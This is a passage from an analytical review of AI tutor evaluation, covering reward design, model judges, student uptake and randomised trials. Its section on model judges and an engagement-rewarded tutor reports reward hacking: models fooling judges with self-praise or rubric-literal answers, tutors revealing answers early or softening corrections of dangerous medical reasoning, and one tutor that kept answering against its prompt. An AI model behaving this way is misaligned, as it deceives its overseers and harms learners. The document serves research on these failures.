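The researchers then tried the fix that the two-activity example suggests. They let the learner advance a stage every two activities and treated the learner as well informed from the third activity on. The original plans' score rose from 0.05 to 0.27, while the score for the trained model's plans fell from 0.42 to 0.34. The gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse. When they assumed faster or slower progress, the gap ranged from −0.02 to 0.15.

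Under the revised score, repetition was no longer the best plan for most kinds of learner, but the original plans often didn't vary in the order the score required. Changes in the revised score also didn't match the changes in the educators' ratings. If generic descriptions caused much of the fall in ratings, no version of the index could have matched the ratings, because the index doesn't measure the descriptions.

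The ratings are a good reason to distrust the higher index, but they don't show how much anyone would have learned, because no student followed any of these plans.

### Training with a model judge

Other tutors learn from a judge that reads the whole conversation. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), a language model gives the tutor one point for each of five qualities, such as managing the student's mental load, encouraging active learning and adapting to the learner. The repetition proof does not apply because this judge can detect that the tutor keeps doing the same thing, but the tutor can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

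*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means extra credit for things other than quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Suppose training raises a tutor's average score from 3 to 4. The tutor's true quality may have risen by 1 point, or it may have fallen by half a point while the bias rose by 1.5. We can't tell which happened from the score alone. Reward hacking means raising a reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose.

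A model judge can pass a check against teachers' ratings and still fail when its scores are used to train a tutor. If the judge overrates all ordinary replies by about the same amount, it will still rank them well. But training pushes the tutor towards unusual replies, including some that the judge overrates by far more, and a check on ordinary replies provides little evidence about these.

Outside tutoring, models have learned to raise their scores without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls.

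*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports how the choice of reward in training affected the behaviour of a tutor for medical students. When the reward emphasised whether students reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections of dangerous medical reasoning.

### A tutor rewarded for engagement

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated a tutor that taught Python by choosing among eight actions. One action, encouragement, raised engagement the most but taught nothing. They tested four versions of the tutor over 120 sessions and 18,000 interactions in total. The table shows mastery on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 27 concepts.

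| What the tutor received rewards for | Share of actions that were encouragement | Gain in mastery, struggling students | Gain in mastery, advanced students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 25.8% | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| A mix of engagement, mastery and suitable teaching | 32.6% | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Mastery | 1.9% | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| The same mix, with limits on the tutor's actions | 12.2% | 0.013 | 0.022 |

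The mixed reward weighted mastery at 50% and engagement at only 30%, yet that tutor chose encouragement most often. The scales of the rewards help explain this, since a reward's influence depends on its size as well as its weight. Before applying the weights, the researchers multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. Encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8, which was worth 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72. An action that raised mastery by 0.01, a typical amount, earned 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 for that gain. The paper gives the value of encouragement as 0.24, which leaves out the multiplication by 3.

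The limits in the last version kept the tutor from teaching concepts before their prerequisites and from choosing too many undemanding actions in a row. The researchers' index of reward hacking fell from 0.317 with the mixed reward alone to 0.102 with the limits. Part of this improvement is built in, because the index counts how often the tutor's actions are too undemanding, and one of the limits restricts such actions. The version rewarded only for mastery scored 0.105 without any limits.

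Rewarding only mastery would be less reliable outside the simulation, which tracks each student's mastery directly. A real tutor has only an estimate, which students can inflate by copying answers.

The simulation shows how a tutor can learn to choose an action that earns rewards without teaching. It doesn't show that encouragement is bad for students, because the researchers assumed that encouragement teaches nothing. They call this a worst case and note that it may keep a struggling student going. The version with limits produced larger gains in mastery than the engagement version, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

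Evidence from real tutoring systems is harder to interpret. *MC-CPO* (2026) found that students answered correctly without the system raising their recorded mastery level in 26.5% of interactions on one platform and 3.1% on another. The paper treats these cases as reward hacking, but a student who has already mastered the skill, or who needs several correct answers to reach the next level, would produce the same record without any reward hacking.

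### Safer ways to use a score

Developers can forbid the shortcuts they know about. *The Assistance Dilemma* rewards a tutor for a simulated student's improvement, but rejects conversations in which the tutor states the answer before the student does or names the key method before any attempt. The rule also covers questions that contain the key step, though the model that enforces it may miss some. The *ClinTutor-R1* tutor receives a large penalty if it fails to correct dangerous reasoning, however well it does otherwise.

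Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend working out what would earn a perfect score before training a tutor to achieve one. Had they done this with their own index, they would have found the five identical activities without training a model or recruiting educators. They also suggest testing adaptation with pairs of learners who differ in only one respect. A tutor that gives a beginner and an advanced student the same plan would then fail, even if the plan scored well on average.

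Developers should also keep some measures out of the reward. A count of repeated choices revealed the problem that the adaptivity index did not detect. If the count became part of the reward, a tutor might learn to vary its activities arbitrarily, and the count would no longer show whether the variety helped.

Educators sometimes prefer a tutor that has been steered towards particular teaching moves. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted a language model's internal activity to favour moves such as giving a hint or inviting reflection. Of 30 teachers, 73.3% preferred the steered conversations to unsteered ones with the same prompt. Chess players also preferred the tutor that Yang and colleagues trained with their simulated student, but neither result shows that students learned more.

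## What students do with the help in deployed tutors

A tutor can follow its policy and still leave students stuck. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), programming students largely agreed that their tutor gave hints instead of full solutions, as its designers intended, but some struggled to turn the hints into working code. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors working with an AI tutor often stepped in because it kept asking Socratic questions that were sound after the student had lost patience with them.

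Uptake is how much students act on a tutor's help, for example by answering its question or changing the line of code it pointed to. Acting on help is the fourth of the five premises in the argument from compliance to learning, and measuring it requires records of real students. Low uptake can explain why a compliant tutor doesn't help, but high uptake is weaker evidence of learning because copying an answer also counts as uptake. Students also have to ask for help. According to Chalkbeat (2026), Khan Academy built Khanmigo into its exercises because students weren't seeking its help as much as the organisation had hoped.

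### From feedback to the next submission

Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, measured uptake in a large introductory programming course at Berkeley. When a student's program fails an automatic test, an AI tutor writes feedback, and the student can resubmit as often as they like. The researchers analysed 10,235 submissions to ten problems used in both autumn 2024 and autumn 2025.

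The tutor ran on GPT-4 in both years, but with different prompts. In 2024 the prompt included the problem, the student's current and earlier code, and the test results. In 2025 it also told the model to choose the student's likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors and address them in its feedback.

As in *ParaStudent*, a language model judged whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the student's next edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. Each message then received two scores:

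relevance = sentences that influenced the edit ÷ all sentences in the message

success = sentences applied correctly ÷ sentences that influenced the edit

If a student acts on two of four sentences and applies one of those two correctly, both scores are 50%. The same language model scored the teaching quality of the messages, including the three qualities at the top of this table.

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
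|---|---|---|
| Identifies a mistake | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Does not reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Relevance, range over five assignments | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Success, range over five assignments | 26–60% | 52–56% |

Both tutors scored so high on teaching quality that there was little room for a difference to show. They differed more on relevance, where the 2025 tutor scored 9 to 21 percentage points higher on every assignment. Its students also used more of the feedback, but they were much better at applying it only on the first two assignments, and on the fourth they did slightly worse.

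The comparison involves real students, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how students respond to feedback. But different students used the two tutors, a year apart, and anything else that changed between those years could explain the gap. Niousha and colleagues plan to test the measures by randomly assigning tutors within one semester.

The relevance score can count a suggestion that the student never read, because students also see which tests failed and may make the same edit on their own. The score is a share of sentences, so a tutor lowers it by adding a sentence of encouragement or an explanation that calls for no edit, even if that sentence is worth reading.

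Tutor messages that revealed the answer, which the teaching policy forbids, had higher average success scores than messages that did not: 67.8% versus 50.9% in 2024, and 79.4% versus 53.0% in 2025. The researchers attribute the difference to students copying the answer. A developer who trained a tutor to raise its success score would probably get one that gives answers away.

### What students found helpful

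Students could rate each message, and did so for about 38% of the submissions. Niousha and colleagues concluded that a rating of "helpful" was more strongly associated with uptake than with teaching quality. Relevance and success both predicted the ratings reliably. When the researchers left uptake out of the analysis, whether the message offered guidance was the only one of the seven teaching-quality measures that reliably predicted the ratings.

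The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because neither set of measures predicted the ratings well. The pseudo-R², which is 0 when the predictors don't help at all and would be 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.0048 for teaching quality, 0.0047 for uptake and 0.0064 for both together. These figures also include the effect of the semester, which itself predicted ratings.

The rating scale also favours uptake. Its top option was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", so students were partly reporting whether their code now worked, which overlaps with the success score. Even perfect predictions of these ratings would provide little evidence about learning, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

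### Students who set their own agenda

An ordinary chat may contain no code to compare, so Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, scored whether students went along with the tutor. A language model rated each student message, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1. A student who simply answers the tutor's question or tries the suggested step gets +1, one who skips the question and asks another gets −0.5, and one who rejects the tutor's approach gets −1.

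They applied this to nine collections of chats. The paper gives the total as 9,490, but the numbers in its table add up to 9,098.

| Who is talking | Average uptake |
|---|---|
| Simulated students and human teachers, school mathematics (MathDial) | 0.75 |
| Simulated students and an AI tutor, literacy | 0.59 |
| Real and simulated students with human tutors, school mathematics | 0.80 |
| Real students and human tutors, school mathematics | 0.76 |
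| Real students and Khan Academy's AI tutor, selected chats | 0.68 |
| University students and an AI tutor for English writing | 0.36 |
| University students and an AI tutor for science and engineering | 0.30 |
| University students and a general chatbot, programming coursework | −0.02 |
| University students and a chatbot that retrieves mathematics course materials | −0.07 |

The first four collections come from research on how tutors should teach, and developers use such dialogues to train and test AI tutors. The other five come from chatbots in real use. Students followed the tutor much less in these, except in the Khan Academy collection, which consists of examples chosen to show effective use.

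Real students with human tutors scored as high on uptake as simulated ones, so having real students doesn't by itself explain low uptake. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students can ignore a chatbot without social consequences, whereas ignoring a person seems rude. This is plausible, but the collections differ in other ways. In the research dialogues the tutor opens with a question, while in the deployed chatbots the student opens with a request. The students also differ in age and subject. The last two chatbots had no instructions to scaffold, so they offered students little guidance to take up.

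Tutors that scaffolded more did not reliably get more uptake from students. The rank correlation between scaffolding and uptake was 0.35 among deployed chatbots instructed to scaffold, 0.31 among those without such instructions, and close to zero in the research dialogues. Even the weak correlations may arise partly because students' behavior affects how much tutors scaffold. In one chat, the science and engineering tutor withheld the answer but gave in when the student demanded it, so it would have received a better compliance score with a cooperative student.

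These results can help developers make simulated students more realistic. Teachers had already complained that the simulated students in MathDial always tried again, and developers can use the uptake scores to measure how far that departs from real use. They could score a simulated student the same way and adjust it until it resists the tutor about as often as real students do.

### When following is not learning

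Under the scoring rules, a student's uptake score can be a poor guide to whether they are learning productively. A student who replies only "I don't know" gets +1, the same as one who works out the answer. In one of the Khan Academy chats, the tutor asked a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asked whether another method would work. That scored −0.5, although choosing between methods is good mathematical practice. Another student scored −1 for supplying their own working after a chatbot had given a full worked solution, though they may have been checking that solution.

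Neagu and colleagues argue that skipping the tutor's questions isn't necessarily bad. A student who skips them may be avoiding the work, or may know exactly which piece of information is missing. Someone who has been stuck for hours may be right to ask for the answer. The chat alone often doesn't reveal the reason, and the study has no test scores to show which students learned.

The scores are also uncertain in the middle of the scale. Two people reviewed 282 chats and on average agreed with the model's scoring in 79% of them. In chats with an average score of about 0.5, where a student follows the tutor and adds an idea or a question, they agreed only 57% of the time.

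### Working between questions

*TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what students do between one question and the next, which neither of these measures captures. Its data come from 480 students in two introductory Python courses, who used a programming platform that logs every edit, test run and chat message. The paper calls the interval between two questions "passive" if the student neither edited nor ran any code during it.

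They then gave the tutor this information. In a morning session, the tutor used its usual prompt, with instructions to begin with questions and give more specific hints if the student made no progress. In an afternoon session of the same course, with the same task, the tutor also received a description of what the student had just been doing and instructions for how to respond. If the student had done nothing since the last reply, the tutor was to take a different angle and end with one concrete thing to try. If the student had written code without testing it, the tutor was usually to suggest running it.

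| | Morning, usual prompt | Afternoon, with recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used the tutor | 48 | 85 |
| Passive intervals | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| Code edits per interval | 11.7 | 23.7 |
| Test runs per interval | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Students who finished the task | 33.3% | 43.5% |

The fall in passive intervals is statistically significant, but the difference in how many students finished is not (*p* = 0.27). Students were not randomly assigned to the sessions, so the afternoon group may have been keener or more able. Some may also have heard about the task from friends in the morning group. The figures leave out students who never used the tutor, 31% in the morning and 21% in the afternoon.

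The outcome is also very close to what the tutor asked for. The afternoon tutor told students to write or run something, and an interval stopped counting as passive as soon as they did. The result is evidence that students did what the tutor suggested, which a simulation could only have assumed, but not that they thought harder. The measure counts running unchanged code as active and spending a minute working through the reply on paper as passive.

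In the data that Barron and colleagues used to define their categories, passive intervals were barely linked even to finishing the task. About 81% of them came from sessions in which the student finished, compared with 84% of intervals with brief coding and testing. Of the 31 students who asked their first question before editing or running anything, 97% finished, compared with 67% of those who had struggled longest before asking.

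The last two figures are weak evidence against "attempt before hint". The students who struggled had probably found the task harder, and those who asked at once may have finished because the tutor worked out much of the answer for them. The study also didn't measure learning, so it can't show which group would have done better on a similar task without the tutor.

### Who asks for help

The students who use help most are often those who find the work hardest, which can make good help look harmful. In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) studied AI feedback in an online web development course. In several comparisons, students who received feedback were more likely to get their next submission right. But on the final project, students who had earlier received feedback in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of the steps, compared with 98.1% for those who had not.

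Students in this comparison chose whether to turn the feedback on. Those who eventually received it were having more trouble beforehand, with a median of 1.5 attempts on the project steps they solved, against 1.0 for students who never received any. This earlier difference is a good reason not to blame the feedback, though it can't fully explain the first comparison, which used a different outcome. Mihaylova and colleagues also didn't measure whether students read the messages.

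*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with a chatbot for mathematical proofs. Students who used the chatbot more did worse in exams, but the group with earlier access to it did no worse than the group without. If using the chatbot had seriously harmed learning, the group with earlier access should have done worse overall. More likely, students used it more often if they were less confident and had struggled more beforehand.

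Selection can also make a policy look more effective than it is. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that students who tried a problem before consulting the AI, checked its replies or corrected its errors got higher exam scores. This fits the reasoning behind "attempt before hint", but, as in the invented example of strong and weak students, students who already know more are more likely to have an attempt to offer. They are also more likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

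### One question later

Some researchers look for signs of learning in the student's next message. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,718 moments when university students seemed confused. Students showed understanding more often after replies that contained an example or comparison, and less often after long replies. However, "I see" was enough to count as understanding. Harder questions may also draw longer replies and leave students more confused regardless of the reply's length.

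In the same course logs, what students did next varied with the help they got. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* reports that students who had just received a complete solution most often asked the chatbot to write something else, while those who had received an explanation most often asked a question about a concept. The level of help added little to predictions of the same students' exam results, although asking about a concept looks more like learning.

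Khan Academy's *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026* (2026) describes checking whether a student who answered a question with Khanmigo's help gets the next question on that skill right without help. For the chemistry student, the next question would be the chlorine problem. A student who had copied the cobalt answer would probably get it wrong, so this check detects much of what an uptake score misses.

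Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* calls the result "a direct measure of independent learning transfer", but that overstates it. The next question tests the same skill, usually soon afterwards, so a right answer doesn't show that the student will remember the skill or can apply it to an unfamiliar kind of problem. The score also rises if the next question is easy or if stronger students start asking for help. When Khan Academy changes Khanmigo, it could rule out both explanations by randomly assigning students to the old or new version and giving both groups the same next question.

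## Randomised trials that measured learning

Random assignment makes two groups of students alike on average, and a test without the tutor shows what they can do alone. If both groups use the same tutor except for one rule, such as "attempt before hint", a difference in test scores is evidence that the rule matters, which is what a designer needs to know when deciding whether to keep it. If one group uses the tutor and the other has ordinary lessons, the difference reflects the combined effect of the tutor, the practice problems, the devices and any change in how teachers run the lesson. This second comparison helps a school decide whether to adopt the tutor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one rule.

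### A plain tutor and a guarded one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Turkey that randomly assigned students to a plain tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, a guarded tutor with prompts designed to protect learning, or no AI. Students who practised with the plain tutor, which used GPT-4, then did worse without it. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades. The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the practice results for both tutors.

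| | Practice, with the tutor | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tutor | 48% better than with no AI | 17% worse than with no AI |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better than with no AI | No clear difference |

Students who used the guarded tutor did much better in practice, but on the exam they did about as well as students who had used no AI. Nobody knows why the practice gains disappeared, though Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some students may have disengaged once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers.

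Guardrails can prevent a harm without producing a gain. Suppose students with no AI average 60 points on the exam, students with the plain tutor score 17% lower, at about 50, and students with the guarded tutor average 60. A trial that compared only the two tutors would correctly show that the guardrails raise scores by about 10 points, or 20%. This would be good evidence that the policy matters, but not that students learn more with the guarded tutor than without AI. The comparison between the two tutors is still the more useful one for a school whose students already do their homework with a chatbot.

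The headline results don't report how often the guarded tutor followed its instructions, so they can't show whether it produced no gain because it sometimes didn't follow them, because students ignored its guidance, or because the guidance didn't teach them much. The guarded tutor also differed from the plain one in several instructions, so the removal of the harm can't be attributed to any single rule.

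### Choosing the next problem

The most direct support for challenge alignment comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The researchers randomly assigned each student to an adaptive sequence of practice problems or to a fixed one that went from easy to hard within each module. All students had the same video lessons and chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort.

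Beginners' programs nearly always fail at first, often over a missing bracket or a typing error, so the software behind the adaptive sequence could not rely on whether students got a problem right first time. Under standard knowledge tracing, no student would ever be counted as having mastered anything. The researchers' model describes each student with three numbers: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach in the module, and learning speed. It keeps many plausible combinations of these numbers and reweights them after each problem, using a language model's judgment of how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the chat was. The software then simulates many possible sequences of difficulty levels, finds the one with the highest predicted final performance, and chooses the next problem at that sequence's first level. It repeats this process after each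 solution.

Students took the final exam on paper, in person and without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. The exam came within about two weeks of the last module but roughly three months after the first, so it partly tested retention. Among the 770 students analysed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The effect was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero (0.008) for students who already knew some Python, but the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

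The result is less certain than the main figure suggests. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, 94 did not take the exam and 29 were flagged for cheating. Chung and colleagues also excluded 154 final-year students because delays meant that the adaptive software started a month late, about halfway through these students' shortened course. With the final-year students included, the estimated effect is 0.11 and no longer significant at the 5% level. The exclusion is defensible because these students received only half of the policy, but excluding students is more convincing when researchers decide to do it before they see the scores. The case also shows how a record of what the software did can help to explain a weak result.

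The adaptive group also received harder problems on average, so the benefit might have come from the difficulty itself and not from matching it to the student. Chung and colleagues tested this using 28 students from an earlier pilot who had received problems of random difficulty. Harder problems had no statistically significant effect on their exam scores, but the sample was too small to exclude a large benefit. Harder problems seemed to help mainly pilot students with previous experience, whereas beginners gained in the main trial. This difference is stronger evidence against difficulty as the explanation, though it also relies on the same 28 students.

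The trial shows that one way of adapting difficulty beat one fixed sequence. It did not compare students given closely matched problems with students given poorly matched ones, so it can't show how much a higher challenge-alignment score improves learning.

### Three teaching styles with similar results

Chung and colleagues also randomised the chatbot's teaching style. One prompt instructed it to have students put the problem in their own words and explain their reasoning. Another emphasised structured, repetitive practice with immediate feedback, and a third made the chatbot a "learning buddy" on the student's level. Exam results did not differ significantly between the three styles.

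The estimates are too imprecise to show that the choice of teaching policy hardly matters. Compared with the learning buddy, the version that asked for explanations had an effect between −0.26 and 0.06 standard deviations, and the version based on practice had an effect between −0.18 and 0.14. Both ranges include a difference nearly as large as the effect of the adaptive sequence.

The three prompts may also have produced much the same conversations. A model told to act as a learning buddy could still ask for explanations, and one told to ask for explanations could drift into short corrections. A compliance measure could check this by counting requests for an explanation under each prompt. If they were three times as common under one prompt as under another, the similar exam results would be evidence about teaching styles, but not if they were equally common, because the tutors would then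 have taught in much the same way.

Although the tutor's prompt was the same across groups, a language model rated students' chats as more productive in the group with the adaptive problem sequence, with more attempts to understand and fewer demands for answers. A score based on transcripts can therefore go up because students received better problems, even if the tutor's rules stay the same.

### More correct answers in a row

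In the experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, the mastery rule produced more runs of three correct answers but no clear improvement on the test a week later. The experiment also randomised whether students had an AI tutor. After a mistake, students without the tutor saw a worked solution, while those with it went through the solution step by step and answered questions along the way.

The researchers also randomly assigned each student to practise one of two topics, then tested everyone on both. Scores on the topic students had not practised show whether one group was simply better at mathematics or took the test more seriously. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor correctly answered the delayed question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The two groups did almost equally well on the equivalent question from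 the other topic. A tutor that taught something would be expected to produce this pattern, but the 3-point gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065).

The tutor's effect was much clearer during practice than a week later, when the gain was small and uncertain. After a mistake, students with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer and completed fewer questions in the lesson. The tutor would therefore have looked worse if judged by progress through the exercises and better if judged by recovery from mistakes, and the later result could not have been read from either measure.

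### Tutors compared with ordinary teaching

The 2024 Ruffle&Riley trial that Adak and colleagues cite compared a whole tutoring package with reading. It found more engagement but no significant gain in short-term learning. Four other trials of whole packages found learning gains.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course. Oreopoulos and Low describe that trial alongside their own. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues let instructors build their own tools.

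| Trial | Students | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Harvard undergraduates, who each had one lesson with the tutor and one in class | A well-designed active-learning class | Immediately after the lesson | Gains about twice as large |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Usual mathematics lessons | Externally written test after eight weeks of lessons | 0.26 standard deviations |
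| Oreopoulos and Low | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The district's regular test at the end of each term | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 university classes | Classes whose instructors introduced AI a term later | Exams without AI, usually supervised and on paper | 0.32 standard deviations |

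The results in the table can't be used to rank the tutors, because the tests, students and comparisons all differ. The effect in Sierra Leone, for example, reflects much more than what Gemini wrote. Teachers set the goals of each lesson and prepared opening questions, students worked in pairs at a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so training alone can't explain the effect, but the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lesson built around it.

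Google and Fab AI recorded how the tutor behaved. In 113,344 messages between students and Gemini, 76.4% of Gemini's messages asked a scaffolding question and 2.1% gave a direct solution. These figures suggest that the tutor mostly behaved as intended, but the report doesn't connect them to test scores. Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more, so students did not benefit equally even though the tutor behaved well on average. The team hopes to link particular tutoring moves to learning in later trials. It will also need to test students later, because data collection ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

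In Tennessee, the main obstacle was that students rarely talked to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low found that the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Even if Khanmigo had followed its policy in every conversation, it would have had little chance to affect learning. The gains were about what would be expected, based on earlier research, from Khan Academy practice without AI.

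In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. The researchers calculated it by dividing the effect in the trial's second year, 0.084, by the share of students still in the remedial programme, about 61%. This is a reasonable estimate for students who stayed in the programme, provided that being assigned to it had no effect on those who had left. But it estimates the effect of taking part in Khan Academy sessions and does not measure the effect of consulting Khanmigo.

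The tools in the university trial did not share a single teaching policy. Instructors built tutors, practice tools, simulations and role-plays, and most of them required students to attempt a problem before receiving an answer. Average scores rose, which is encouraging for "attempt before hint", but Li and colleagues did not have enough classes to tell which designs worked. Scores rose even though at least one tool did not follow its designer's instructions. One professor changed a tutor's prompt several times, but it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

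### Thirteen tutors and a score for teaching

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both behaviour and learning. The trial randomly assigned 2,383 adults to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. Before and after the session, participants took different versions of a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as those with a human tutor.

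Northcutt and colleagues also scored the transcripts with six fixed rules that check for teaching moves such as asking the student to explain, responding to a specific mistake, and leaving room for an attempt before showing a solution. Some tutors with low scores still produced gains similar to those from human tutors. The researchers suspect that faster replies made up for weaker teaching. In the mathematics sessions, students wrote more when replies came faster, students who wrote more got more practice problems right, and those who got more right improved more. None of these links was statistically significant in the verbal sessions.

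This is evidence that a tutor can raise scores on an immediate test without a high score for teaching. It is weaker evidence about whether a given tutor would teach better if it followed these rules more often, because the 13 tutors used different models and settings and so also differed in accuracy, speed and style. The teaching score is also crude. A move counts fully if it appears once in an hour, which favours talkative tutors and long sessions. Nobody in the trial practised GRE problems for an hour without a tutor, so some of the 6 points may have come from practice alone.

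### A trial that answers both questions

A trial could connect compliance with learning in five steps:

1. Randomly assign students to two versions of one tutor that differ in a single rule, such as whether they must make an attempt before getting a hint. A third group practises the same problems without a tutor, to show whether either version produces a gain or merely avoids a harm.
2. Apply the same adherence check to the messages of both versions, including the one without the rule.
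3. Log what students do with the help, such as whether they act on a hint.
4. Test everyone without the tutor at the end and again some weeks later, and include problems of an unfamiliar kind.
5. Publish the planned analysis before seeing the scores.

Comparing the two versions on adherence, uptake and test scores gives three results, all protected by random assignment. Together they are much more informative than the scores alone:

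| Adherence differs | Uptake differs | Test scores differ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The trial did not really test the rule |
| Yes | No | No | The tutor changed but students did not respond |
| Yes | Yes | No | Students used the help without learning more, or the trial was too small |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule improves learning (or harms it), perhaps through uptake |

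The "perhaps" in the last row is there because the three results don't show that one caused the next. A mediator is a step through which a treatment has its effect. If the rule changes what the tutor does, and this change makes students learn more, adherence is a mediator. Researchers usually test for one with two equations. With *Z* for the version of the tutor, *M* for the possible mediator and *Y* for the test score, they are:

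*M* = constant + *aZ* + error

*Y* = constant + *c*′*Z* + *bM* + error

The indirect effect, which goes through the mediator, is *a* × *b*. The direct effect is *c*′, and the two add up to the total effect.

Chung and colleagues estimated how much of the adaptive sequence's effect came through the time students spent on the platform. The indirect effect through time was 0.193 standard deviations and the direct effect was −0.031, for a total of 0.162. If these estimates are causal, the adaptive sequence worked entirely by getting students to spend longer on the problems. The researchers warn that the estimates may not be causal, because they randomised the sequence of problems but not the time students spent.

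### How a mediator can mislead

Suppose a new policy raises every student's score by 3 points because the problems are better chosen. The policy also makes every student spend two more hours on the platform, but they learn nothing from the extra time.

| Students | Hours, old policy → new | Score, old policy → new |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | 10 → 12 | 70 → 73 |
| Less keen | 6 → 8 | 64 → 67 |

Under either policy, keen students spend four more hours than other students and score six points higher, so each hour appears to be worth 1.5 points. The two-hour difference between the policies then appears to explain 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, which is the whole effect, and none of it is attributed to the better problems. The analysis is wrong because keenness affects both time and scores, and the equations leave it out.

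In the Taipei trial, the indirect effect would fall to zero if the unmeasured influences on time and on exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3. Chung and colleagues consider the result robust to moderate confounding, but differences in students' motivation could plausibly produce a correlation that large.

Adherence has further problems as a mediator. Students influence it, since strong students rarely ask for a hint before attempting the problem. Students who never trigger the rule have no adherence score, and dropping them would undo the random assignment, because the rule itself may change who asks for help. If code enforces the rule in one version, every student using that version has 100% adherence, which leaves little variation for separating the effect of adherence from the effect of the version itself.

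Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising adherence directly, because the tutor is software. They could randomly assign each student to a tutor that enforces "attempt before hint" 50%, 75% or 100% of the times it applies. If learning rose steadily with the level of enforcement, that would show that adherence to this rule improves learning in that setting. The experiment wouldn't work with human teachers, because they can't break a rule at random a set percentage of the time.

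Uptake is harder to randomise, since researchers can only encourage students to use the help. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which some elementary-school students had a human tutor beside them to keep them engaged with an AI literacy tutor. Without the human tutor, students who used the AI tutor at all averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. The human tutors raised average use by 1 to 4 minutes, and, as Oreopoulos and Low note, achievement did not improve. The increase was too small to show much about the effect of regular use. Even if scores had risen, the cause might have been something other than more use of the AI tutor, such as children enjoying an adult's attention.

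### What it costs to detect a small effect

Trials like these need a great many students. Li and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in schools in which the median improvement was 0.10 standard deviations. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of students needed is:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

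The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 students per group and 3,140 in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, halving the effect size quadruples the number of students needed.

| Trial looking for an effect of 0.1 | Students per group |
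|---|---|
| Each student assigned at random, final test only | 1,570 |
| The same, with a pre-test that has a correlation of 0.7 with the final test | 800 |
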